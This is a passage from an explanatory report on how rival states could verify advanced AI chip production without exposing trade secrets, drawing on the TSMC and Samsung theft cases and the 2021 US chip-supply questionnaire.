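# Verifying advanced chip production without revealing trade secrets

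## How advanced chips are made, what is secret, and what inspectors would check

Verifying chip production means checking what another state's chip factories make. Governments that wanted to limit or track the hardware behind artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to do this, since rivals are unlikely to trust each other's figures. But the factories' methods are valuable secrets, and an inspector who sees enough to check a factory's output may also see enough to help a competitor copy those methods.

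*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines "verification" as any means by which the parties to an agreement can judge whether the others are keeping it. Some means are unilateral, such as studying satellite images or running spies, which a state can do without anyone's permission. Others are cooperative, where an inspected party tries to show that it is complying and an inspecting party weighs the evidence. Under mutual verification, each state does both. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that verification should not compromise security or proprietary information, a condition that is central here.

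No rival states are known to have inspected each other's most advanced chip factories. The closest evidence comes from thefts, government demands for data, arms-control inspections in other industries, and laboratory experiments.

### From a design to a finished chip

An AI chip begins at a chip designer such as Nvidia, which owns no factories. *Fab Forensics*, by Bloom, Narahari and Simha, describes the usual design process. Engineers describe what the chip should do in a specialised programming language. Software turns this description into a list of logic gates and their connections, and other software then assigns every gate and wire a position. The resulting layout file, typically in the GDS-II format, is a large database of polygons that together draw every layer of the chip.

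The designer's secrets at this stage are its product plans and the chip's architecture, meaning how the chip divides up calculations and moves data. By the end of this stage, as Bloom and colleagues point out, the layout file in effect contains the whole design. Designers also license ready-made blocks from outside firms, so the file often contains those firms' secrets too, and a designer willing to show it to an inspector might not be free to do so.

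The designer sends the file to a foundry, a company whose factories (fabs) make chips that other firms have designed. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). By then the foundry has already had to give the designer confidential rules about which shapes its process can print. Foundry staff edit the polygons to suit their machines, for example by widening lines that would come out too thin. They then make the masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. An advanced chip needs dozens. A mask set combines the designer's circuit with the foundry's corrections, so it contains both companies' secrets.

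Bloom and colleagues doubt that a thief could do much with stolen masks in a fab that used different technology. They worry more about the layout file, which a single dishonest employee could alter, sell, or copy to make counterfeits. Employees acting together could also make more chips than the customer ordered and sell the surplus, which is called overbuilding.

Production itself starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then projects the pattern of one mask onto the film, and other machines etch away material, deposit new material, polish the surface and measure the result. The fab repeats the cycle layer by layer, through many hundreds of steps over roughly three months. For the finest layers the leading fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, with light of 13.5 nanometres' wavelength. (A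 nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Names such as "3-nanometre" label a generation of process, or node, and no longer match any one measurement on the chip.)

In chip production, a foundry most closely guards its process recipe, which specifies the exact settings, materials and order of steps. Because each step affects later ones, engineers need years of trial and error to develop a working recipe. Records of failed attempts are also very valuable, because they would help a competitor avoid the same mistakes.

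Some of the trade secrets in a foundry belong to the companies that make its machines. ASML, the Dutch company that builds EUV machines, keeps much of how they work internally from the foundries that buy them, and sends its own engineers to service them. A foundry therefore cannot tell an inspector everything about the equipment on its floor.

When a wafer is complete, a tester touches the contacts of each die, a chip not yet cut from the wafer, to check whether it works. A wafer has room for about sixty dies the size of a large AI processor, and some will have defects. The share that work is called the yield. It is among the foundry's most sensitive numbers because it determines the cost of each good chip and shows how well the foundry has mastered a new process.

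The next step is packaging, which for an AI chip means mounting the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. The memory makers also have recipes and yields to protect. After a final test, the chips go to companies that build them into servers, which go mostly to the owners of large data centres. No single company knows every customer and how much each one buys. The foundry knows what each designer ordered, the designer knows who bought the product, and packaging firms, memory makers and server builders can each infer some of this information from their own orders.

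### Why a lost trade secret stays lost

The law protects most of this information as trade secrets. Members of the World Trade Organization, including the United States, China and Taiwan, have agreed on a minimum definition. A trade secret must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

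A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to a method, usually for twenty years, in return for publishing it. A trade secret has no expiry date, but its owner has no claim against a competitor who discovers the same thing independently. In many countries, including the United States, the owner also has no claim against a competitor who learns the secret by buying the product and taking it apart.

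If someone steals a trade secret, a court can punish the thief, award damages and order a rival to stop using the information, but it cannot make the rival's engineers forget which material solved a problem at which step. If the information becomes generally known, it loses its legal protection as a trade secret. Taiwan prosecuted people over the 2025 theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets, but a Taiwanese court has no comparable power over a foreign government or a factory it funds.

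A company that let inspectors in without binding them to confidentiality might weaken its legal claim to have taken "reasonable steps" to protect its trade secrets. Under US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if nobody leaves the country, so a company that wanted to cooperate could still need its government's permission.

### Three things a verifier might want to know

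A verifier might ask how many chips of a given kind a fab made, whether the chips match an agreed design, or whether the inspected party has undeclared fabs, meaning ones it left out of its formal statement of sites and output. Each question requires different evidence and puts different secrets at risk.

Counting looks the simplest. The number of working chips is

*working chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield*

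Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each and ships 400,000 working chips. An inspector who knows these figures can calculate that the yield is two thirds. But if inspectors couldn't check the yield, the fab could claim it was 60%, report 360,000 working chips, and keep the other 40,000 by recording them as scrap. An agreement could instead limit the number of wafers or dies, regardless of how many dies work. The inspected party would then use up part of its allowance on chips it had to throw away, which is a real disadvantage, though perhaps a smaller one than revealing its yield.

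The inspector also has to recognise the right kind of chip, because the same production line may make processors for phones and for data centres. Finished chips are currently easy to tell apart because AI chips are large and sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Chips on a half-finished wafer are harder to tell apart without some knowledge of the design.

Matching a chip to a design matters if an agreement permits only certain chips, such as those below a performance limit or those with a monitoring circuit. The inspector would check that the chip contains the agreed circuits and no hardware Trojan, which is a hidden, unauthorised change. The obvious method is to compare the chip with its layout file, but that is the file the designer least wants to hand over. Imaging the chip also exposes some of the foundry's work, such as the shape of its transistors. This exposure is limited because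 anyone who buys the chip can already put it under a microscope, and the images show what the foundry built but not the settings it used.

To find undeclared fabs, inspectors would rely mainly on evidence from outside the declared ones, such as satellite images, power use, shipments of machines and the movements of specialist staff. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving a negative among the basic challenges of verification, and it applies fully here because a clean inspection of ten sites doesn't show that there is no eleventh. ASML's sales records would help, since an EUV machine is about the size of a bus and only ASML makes them. The records would not be enough, because a fab can make fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines if it accepts more steps and lower yields. The search could also put unrelated secrets at risk, since a state might have to open military or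 intelligence sites that have nothing to do with chips, just to show that they contain no fab.

| Secret and its holder | Counting chips | Matching a design | Finding undeclared fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and layout (designer) | Low risk, if the inspector can recognise the finished chip | High risk | Almost none |
| Process recipe (foundry) | High risk inside the fab, low at the exit | Some, through images of the chip | Some, if inspectors enter a suspect site |
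| Yield (foundry) | High risk, if the inspector sees both wafers and working chips | Low risk | Almost none |
| Machine internals (toolmaker) | Some risk inside the fab | Almost none | Low risk: inspectors need to locate machines and have no reason to open them |
| Customers and volumes (several) | High risk, because volume is what the inspector counts | Low risk | Some, through machine sales and capacity estimates |

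### How a rival's inspector differs from a customer's auditor

Foundries already let some outsiders in. A large customer may send auditors to look at quality or security. But the customer has signed a contract and can be sued under it [sic]

The foundry wants the customer's order. The customer depends on the foundry for its chips, so it has strong reasons to keep what it learns confidential. It also usually has no fab in which to use a stolen recipe.

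An inspector from a rival state may work for a government that owns or subsidises a competing foundry. The inspector may also be an engineer who can memorise a list of machines and the order in which wafers pass through them, and who will be beyond the reach of the courts in the foundry's country after going home. Sending someone who knows less about chips reduces the risk, but also makes it less likely that the inspector will notice a deception. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as the location or capacity of computing hardware, could reveal other strategic information. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would show compliance may also make a state less secure, or its leaders may believe that it does.

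The risks are also uneven, because a Chinese foundry has more to learn from TSMC's recipes than TSMC has from a Chinese foundry's. China would have reason to be cautious too. Inspectors could discover where its production is weakest and which foreign machines it still relies on, and Washington could target new export controls at those points. Since TSMC does most of its advanced production in Taiwan, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would also need Taiwan's consent, though neither formally recognises it as a state.

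### Five ways of showing less

Arms-control officials and cryptographers have developed several ways to check a claim while limiting what the checker learns, and five of them come up repeatedly in the debate about chips.

- Managed access is inspection under agreed limits, such as covered equipment or restricted routes, that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. A lawyer who works from home locks the case files away before a plumber comes to look at the boiler. The lawyer then walks the plumber straight to it and stays in the room.
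- Portal monitoring is permanent checking of everything that leaves or enters a site, without entry to the site itself. A guard at a warehouse gate compares each lorry's load with its delivery note. The guard never goes inside to see how the staff pack the goods.
- An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. A scanner at the door of a bar reads a guest's identity card and lights up green or red. The door staff learn whether the guest is old enough, but not the guest's birthday or address.
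- A cryptographic commitment is a short published code that fixes a record, so that nobody can change the record unnoticed, and that does not reveal it. Before a football match, someone writes down a prediction, seals it in an envelope and gives it to a friend. The friend cannot read it yet, and the writer cannot swap it after the final whistle.
- A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Someone who has found the hidden figure in a crowded picture lays a much larger sheet of card over the page, with a small hole that shows only the figure. A friend sees that the figure is there but gets no clue to where on the page it is.

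A digital commitment normally uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code and that nobody knows how to reverse. The person making the commitment first adds a long random number to the record. Without it, an inspector could work out a simple record, such as a monthly wafer count, by running every figure from one to a million through the same function and seeing which one produced the published code.

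Bloom and colleagues proposed putting a security chip in each workstation in the fab. The security chip would hash every edit to the layout file, along with who made it, where and when, and send the signed result to the designer. The fab would then print the final hash onto the chips through the masks, so that the designer could compare a finished chip with the log. The scheme assumes that the fab's owner is honest and that only individual employees might cheat. Between rival states, the owner is the main suspect, so the security hardware would have to come from a source that both sides trusted. The scheme also would not count chips, because one set of masks prints the same code on every chip in a production run.

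None of the cryptographic methods can show that a digital record matches the physical wafers, so someone still has to connect the two. For example, a fab can commit to a false wafer count, and a proof about a layout file does not show that the fab used that file.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

Chip production is of interest because AI depends on computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for basing verification on computing power: advanced AI needs it, large installations are hard to hide, states can deny others access to it, they can measure it, and few companies supply it. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide. Most detailed proposals would check chips in data centres, but such checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. A reliable production count would give inspectors a total to compare with the number they find. The board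 also warns that smuggling or tampering on the way from the fab would undermine later checks.

Very few companies would have to take part. The board puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced AI chips at about 90%. TSMC's share of all foundry revenue, which includes much older kinds of chip, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). In the same ranking, Samsung came second with 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4% (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. With so few companies, inspectors would have fewer sites to check, but one serious leak at TSMC could expose the methods behind most of the world's supply.

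TSMC's newest process was not yet the main source of AI chips. In the second quarter, orders for AI server processors kept its 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines full, while its 2-nanometre process brought in revenue for the first time. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* that the 2-nanometre process accounted for 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, against 33% for 3-nanometre and 28% for 5-nanometre. Inspectors checking AI chips could therefore have skipped the most sensitive production lines, at least where TSMC kept the generations in separate buildings. This will probably change, since AI chips tend to move to newer processes over time.

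The US and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, had met three times during the year. At their September summit in Washington, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Inspections of chip factories by an international body would presumably face that objection.

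Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said the two sides had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety, which remains unconfirmed.

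Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the disagreements the presidents left unresolved. None of the published accounts of either summit mentions an agreement to declare, limit or inspect chip production. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.

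## The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets and the cost of disclosure

Thefts by employees give some idea of how much harm an inspector could do. One case in Taiwan and one in South Korea have led to convictions, and the court reports describe fairly well what the employees took, who wanted it and how much it helped.

### Photographs of TSMC's screens

Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC's Fab 12 before joining the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron is Japan's largest maker of chip equipment and a major supplier to TSMC. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), prosecutors said Chen spent about two years, up to the first half of 2025, asking former colleagues for confidential information. The information was meant to help Tokyo Electron sell more machines for TSMC's newest processes.

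Two engineers who still worked at TSMC, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, agreed to help. They met Chen in restaurants or private homes, logged in to TSMC's database remotely and let Chen photograph the screen with a phone. 快科技's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026) reports that a dozen or so documents were taken. A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database and borrowed passwords from colleagues who did not know the reason, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). The material included details of etching equipment for the 2-nanometre process and experimental results. nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* reports more than 1,000 images. Both figures may be right, since one document can fill many screens.

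TSMC found irregularities in an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities on 8 July 2025. By the end of the month prosecutors had detained Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko, and the case became public in August. Prosecutors charged the three with stealing trade secrets and with offences involving "national core key technologies", a category that Taiwan's National Security Act protects. In January 2026 prosecutors brought further charges, including against Chen Wei-chieh, against the Tokyo Electron subsidiary, and against Lu Yi-yin, an employee of the subsidiary whom they accused of destroying evidence.

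On 27 April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Lu received a suspended sentence. The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (US$4.8 million), of which it could pay NT$100 million to TSMC as compensation and the rest to the treasury. This was the first case against a company under the act. Wu and Ko did not appeal. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court rejected the other two engineers' appeals on 30 July.

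The judge thought that Chen Li-ming had mainly wanted to do better at work, according to the Associated Press report in WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found any organisational involvement. It had earlier said there was no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties. But investigators found TSMC documents in the subsidiary's cloud storage, including some on other processes below 14 nanometres.

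The case is only weak evidence of what a competing foundry could gain, because the recipient made machines and wanted to sell them to TSMC. TSMC kept the supplier, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that the two companies still worked well together, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026).

In a newer case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager in July 2026 for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China. The case grew out of an investigation into a suspected spy network linked to the Chinese military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). The charge is unproven, but it suggests that military spies and commercial rivals may be after the same files.

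### Samsung's recipe and twelve pages of notes

In the South Korean case, the recipient was a direct competitor, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM. DRAM is the working memory in computers and, when stacked, the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. According to *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China* (Shaik, 2025), Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (over $1 billion) on an 18-nanometre DRAM process, which went into mass production in February 2016. CXMT started up four months later.

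Prosecutors say that CXMT had a written plan, "Project Hefei", named after its home city. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, the alleged plan was to obtain Samsung's Process Recipe Plan by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and be starting 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. The recipe plan sets out about 600 steps, with the equipment, materials and methods for each.

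CXMT first tried to work from what its recruits remembered. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, relying heavily on Jeon, a former Samsung manager who planned equipment purchases at CXMT. Jeon said that the company's first recipe was poor. CXMT was then joined by an engineer called Park, who had worked on Samsung's process and, before leaving, hand-copied information about it onto twelve notebook pages. CXMT soon completed a recipe of 615 steps, whose order hardly changed afterwards. In 2018 it spent 1.5 trillion won on equipment for a whole production line all at once. Jeon told the court that no company would take that risk without a recipe it knew would work.

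Jeon's word needs some caution, because Jeon denied the charges throughout the first trial, which ended in a seven-year sentence, and confessed only on appeal. In October 2026, the appeal court reduced the sentence to five years (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*). Most of the other defendants deny knowing that anyone had stolen the recipe, and say former Samsung engineers put the process together from experience. The physical evidence against that defence includes a file with photographs of Samsung's recipe plan, which investigators found in 2022 while searching a server in a different case. Prosecutors also found a 98.2% match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's (VnExpress, *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*). Park is a fugitive in China.

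Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone, about three times what the process had cost to develop. They expect the eventual damage to the South Korean economy to reach at least tens of trillions of won. The sales estimate is based on the fall in DRAM exports that year, according to Financial News. It probably overstates the effect of Park's notes, because CXMT also spent years on its own engineering and, prosecutors say, obtained SK Hynix's technology through a supplier. *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”* (유, 2026) puts CXMT's share of the world DRAM market at about 5%, while Tom's Hardware gives 10%.

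### Why the documents were not enough

CXMT began mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023, seven years after Park copied the notes and about five years behind the alleged plan. DIGITIMES reports that later development teams still had to validate and test the technology. Prosecutors say that three members of the second team each received between 1.5 and 3 billion won over four to six years, three to five times their Samsung pay. CXMT is unlikely to have paid that much if the documents had been enough on their own.

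Part of the reason is that a recipe is specific to particular machines. An etching step that works in one machine may cut too deep in another model, or even in another machine of the same model. The recipe gives the settings that worked but not necessarily why, so a new team may not know which settings it can safely change. Experienced staff can often tell from a faulty wafer which step to check. Prosecutors nonetheless believe the leak saved CXMT a great deal of trial and error, and that seems likely even if CXMT took seven years.

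Copying TSMC's 2-nanometre process would be even harder for a Chinese foundry, because TSMC relies on EUV machines, which export controls keep out of China. An older process might be more valuable to such a foundry. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and a Chinese foundry would want to know how. Inspections of older lines, not just the newest one, could therefore expose valuable secrets.

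### How long each secret stays useful

The two cases mostly concern recipes and equipment. Other information ages at different speeds, and the lifetimes below are rough estimates.

| Information | What a rival could do with it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Process recipe | Skip years of experiments, if it has similar machines | Years, for as long as customers buy chips of that generation |
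| Records of failed experiments | Avoid the same dead ends | Years, because some problems recur in later processes |
| Yield | Estimate a competitor's costs and output | Months on a new process, longer on a mature one |
| Equipment list | Order the same machines, or block their export | Several years, until the fab replaces them |
| Volumes | Plan capacity and see which products are scarce | A few months |
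| Customers | Make them a better offer | Until they announce the product or change supplier |
| Product plans | Time a competing launch | Until the product goes on sale |

By the prosecutors' figures, the theft of Samsung's recipe was still costing the company sales in 2024, although Samsung had moved on to newer generations by then. A secret can remain valuable to a company several years behind even after it stops mattering to the leader.

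Some secrets last only until the chip goes on sale. The analysis firm TechInsights takes chips apart and sells what it finds. Its *Samsung 1a 16Gb LPDDR5X DRAM Process Full Flow Report* reconstructs how Samsung makes a newer memory chip, with simulated images of the steps. The firm has also analysed the iPhone 18 Pro's processor, which TSMC makes on its 2-nanometre process. A competitor can buy a good description of a chip's structure, but not the manufacturer's process recipe.

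The law can still treat a leaked technology as advanced after the market considers it outdated. In another South Korean case, a former SK Hynix employee leaked files while trying to move to a Chinese competitor. An appeal court ruled that whether the technology counted as "advanced" depended on its status at the time of the leak, according to 서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026). An inspector who leaked a secret could presumably not use as a defence that it became widely known a few years later.

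Yield is much harder to learn from outside. Fan and Li reported in *South Korean press challenge CXMT's 80% DDR5 yield claims* that in December 2024 Chinese media put CXMT's yield for a newer type of memory at 80%, while a South Korean outlet put it at 10–20%. Both sides had national reasons to prefer their own number. At 80%, the same wafers would produce four to eight times as many working chips as at 10–20%.

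Production volumes are only partly secret. TSMC has said that five fabs would begin volume production of 2-nanometre chips in 2026, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. Taipei Times (2026) reported that TSMC also expects its capacity for these chips to grow by 70% a year until 2028, which would nearly triple it in two years. TSMC keeps the details secret, such as how many wafers each customer orders. Governments have asked chipmakers for such figures before.

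### What a military planner would want

For a rival's armed forces, the most useful figure is probably the number of working chips a country can make. Suppose a country can process 20,000 wafers of AI processors a month, with 60 dies on each. It would get 360,000 working chips a month at a yield of 30%, and 960,000 at 80%. A planner who knew the true figure could estimate how quickly the country could expand the computing power it uses to analyse intelligence, design weapons or run cyber operations. In a war, the planner could also estimate how long the country would need to replace destroyed data centres.

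Most weapons contain older chips, because armed forces keep equipment for decades, so an agreement about AI chips might not cover the production lines for those older chips. But a foundry can make data-centre processors and specialised chips for a defence ministry at the same site. A full list of its orders might reveal that a secret programme exists and roughly how large it is. Even the customer's name, which is fairly harmless for a phone chip, would then be worth hiding.

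Inspectors inside a plant could also find its weak points. A fab needs a steady supply of electricity, very pure water and specialised gases, and even a short power cut can ruin wafers that are partway through production. Without seeing any of the recipe, an inspector could discover that one gas-purification unit serves the whole site, which might be a secret even though a large fab's location is not. This matters particularly in Taiwan, where an inspector might report to a government that claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

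The last danger is that inspectors might help their own side get round export controls. By comparing a fab's equipment list with the list of banned machines, an engineer could work out which bans actually hinder production, which steps can use a substitute, and what to stockpile before the rules tighten. Washington could also use a fab's equipment list to target new controls, so the list is sensitive whichever side is inspecting. A foundry might find it easier to reveal some of its wafer counts than its equipment list.

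### How governments guard this knowledge

Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has set prison terms of up to twelve years for taking secrets about core technologies on behalf of China or another foreign power. The government's list of those technologies includes the manufacture of chips at 14 nanometres and below, and the key gases, chemicals and equipment used in it. Chen Li-ming asked Chen Wei-chieh for material in those categories. The act also means TSMC could not agree to an intrusive inspection on its own authority. If a manager gave an inspector a recipe without the government's permission, both might be committing a crime.

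South Korea has a similar category, "national core technology", and Jeon was convicted partly for leaking it abroad. Since October 2022 US citizens have needed a licence to help Chinese fabs make advanced chips, so an American inspector visiting one would have to avoid giving even casual technical advice.

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Alsaidi, 2026, *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains*). Taiwan was not among the signatories, and Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to sign the following week. The signatories set up five working groups, and the wider initiative behind the declaration includes coordinated export controls. They also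 promised to do more to protect AI technology that could give a hostile actor significant military or intelligence advantages (박, 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*).

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public. An inspection agreement would therefore need exceptions to secrecy and export rules on both sides, which were getting stricter in the same weeks that Trump and Xi were discussing AI.

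### Would an inspector do the same damage?

A chipmaker could use the Samsung case to argue against any inspection. Twelve pages of notes apparently helped a competitor finish a recipe of more than 600 steps, and an inspector with a good memory could leave with that much information.

The difficulty with this argument is that the twelve pages came from Park, who had worked on the process and knew which details mattered. A visitor to a modern fab sees closed machines and sealed boxes carrying wafers between them on overhead tracks, but not the settings, which are in the computers. The conspirators in the TSMC case met in restaurants and photographed screens, not the factory floor. In CXMT's first attempt, several former Samsung engineers reportedly pooled their memories and still produced a poor recipe. A visitor with no access to the database would presumably do worse.

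This holds only if inspectors don't see the fab's records, and they would have good reasons to ask for them. To check a wafer count, for example, they might want the log of every step each wafer went through, which would reveal the order of the steps and the machines used. Such requests are the main danger to the recipe. Fabs would have to prove their output without handing over the log, or accept that an inspector will learn part of the process.

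The firms have a stronger argument about equipment. An inspector on the factory floor could note the makers and models of the machines, count them and estimate how busy they were. That is close to what Tokyo Electron's salesman wanted, and it would interest a competing toolmaker or an export-control official even more. The fab could cover nameplates, but an experienced engineer can recognise many machines by their shape. Inspectors who returned every few months could also see which machines the fab had replaced, and guess which parts of its process were giving trouble.

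Excluding inspectors would not stop leaks, since TSMC and Samsung both lost secrets to people they had trained and trusted. Chen Li-ming's requests went on for nearly two years before TSMC reported them, and investigators found the photographs of Samsung's recipe only six years after Park made the notes. nacicankaya adds that insiders who can photograph secrets might also be able to alter production records, which is one argument for committing to those records cryptographically. TSMC's decision to keep buying from Tokyo Electron suggests that it will accept some risk from outsiders when it needs what they provide. A rival state's inspectors would offer it nothing comparable, so Taiwan's government would probably have to give TSMC an incentive to admit them, or order it to.

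Inspections could also create new insiders. Chen relied on old friendships, and CXMT recruited Jeon through its chief technology officer's interpreter. Inspectors who spent weeks at a fab would get to know its engineers, and some inspectors might be there to find out which engineers were unhappy or in debt. Searching the inspectors' bags would not prevent this. The fab could let inspectors speak only to a few designated staff who have no access to the recipe, and require those staff to report any later contact or job offer.

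## What chipmakers have already shown to governments and auditors

Chipmakers also knowingly share some of their secrets with officials who can pressure them and customers who pay them. How they negotiated those disclosures is probably a better guide than their public statements to what they would accept from an inspector.

### The American questionnaire of 2021

In 2021 a worldwide chip shortage was halting car factories. On 24 September the US Commerce Department published questions for American and foreign companies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). It asked chipmakers and their suppliers thirteen questions and chip buyers another thirteen, with answers due by 8 November.

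The bureau asked chipmakers which process generations they could make and what they had sold each year since 2019. For the products with the largest backlogs, it asked for the past month's sales and the places where the company made and packaged them. It also asked about delivery times for each phase of production, stocks of finished and half-finished goods, spare capacity, and how the company allocated chips when it could not fill every order. The bureau did not ask for yields or process recipes. Its request for each product's three largest customers, and the share of sales that went to each, caused the most trouble.

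Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department had "other tools" to make companies hand over data, as Gadgets 360 (2021) reported. One was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry.

TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Apple alone accounted for about a quarter of TSMC's sales. Taiwan's economics ministry said its chipmakers would not give up trade secrets unless their customers agreed, and one investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from naming customers to foreign governments. South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, called the scope of the US request for supply chain data "vast" and said it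 included trade secrets (Kim (2021)).

Some of this resistance came from contracts. An industry official quoted by Kim in *'Client List Can Be Omitted'... US Eases Semiconductor Information Submission Pressure* said that supply contracts kept all customer information confidential, and that a chipmaker could face large penalties or lose the business for disclosing it. Even a chipmaker willing to name its customers to Washington would therefore have needed their permission.

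The Japan Times (2021) reported that the South Korean firms negotiated with Washington over how much data to submit. A few days before the deadline, the Commerce Department reportedly agreed to accept sales figures by industry instead of customer names. Samsung and SK Hynix then grouped their sales under headings such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile", according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021).

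The bureau's rules let a company file a confidential version, with a legal justification for the secrecy, alongside a public version without the sensitive parts. Samsung asked the bureau to keep its entire filing confidential, while SK Hynix made some of its answers public. TSMC filed one public questionnaire and two restricted documents, according to Caixin Global's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). The company said none of them contained customer-specific information.

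South Korea's industry minister, Moon Sung-wook, went to Washington the day after the deadline and asked US Commerce Secretary Raimondo not to repeat the exercise. Raimondo called it unavoidable in exceptional circumstances and promised to handle trade secrets strictly (Kwon, in *Moon Seung-wook, Minister of Industry, Urges US Commerce Secretary*). Because companies tolerated this settlement only once, it is limited evidence that they would accept inspections, which would have to continue for years.

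### What the totals could and could not tell Washington

Chipmakers and their customers gave U.S. officials most of the information they wanted about the chip shortage. The Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) drew on more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chipmaker. For the chips that were hardest to get, the median buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days. The main bottleneck was fab capacity, and the shortages were concentrated in older types of chips, such as microcontrollers made on 40 to 250 nanometre processes. The department published medians and did not attribute figures to any named company.

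Officials had only the companies' own word for all of this. Both sellers and buyers had filled in forms, so officials could in principle have checked a chipmaker's reported sales to a carmaker against the carmaker's reported purchases. But the chipmakers protected their customers by replacing names with sector totals, so nobody could match individual sales that way, and officials lost the detail that would have helped most in catching a false answer.

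Totals would also hide less about individual companies for AI chips. A median across dozens of companies reveals little about any one of them, but TSMC makes such a large share of the most advanced AI chips that a published total would be close to its own figure. Dividing the total by type of customer would not help much either, because a few designers, Nvidia above all, place most of the orders.

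### What companies disclosed for subsidies

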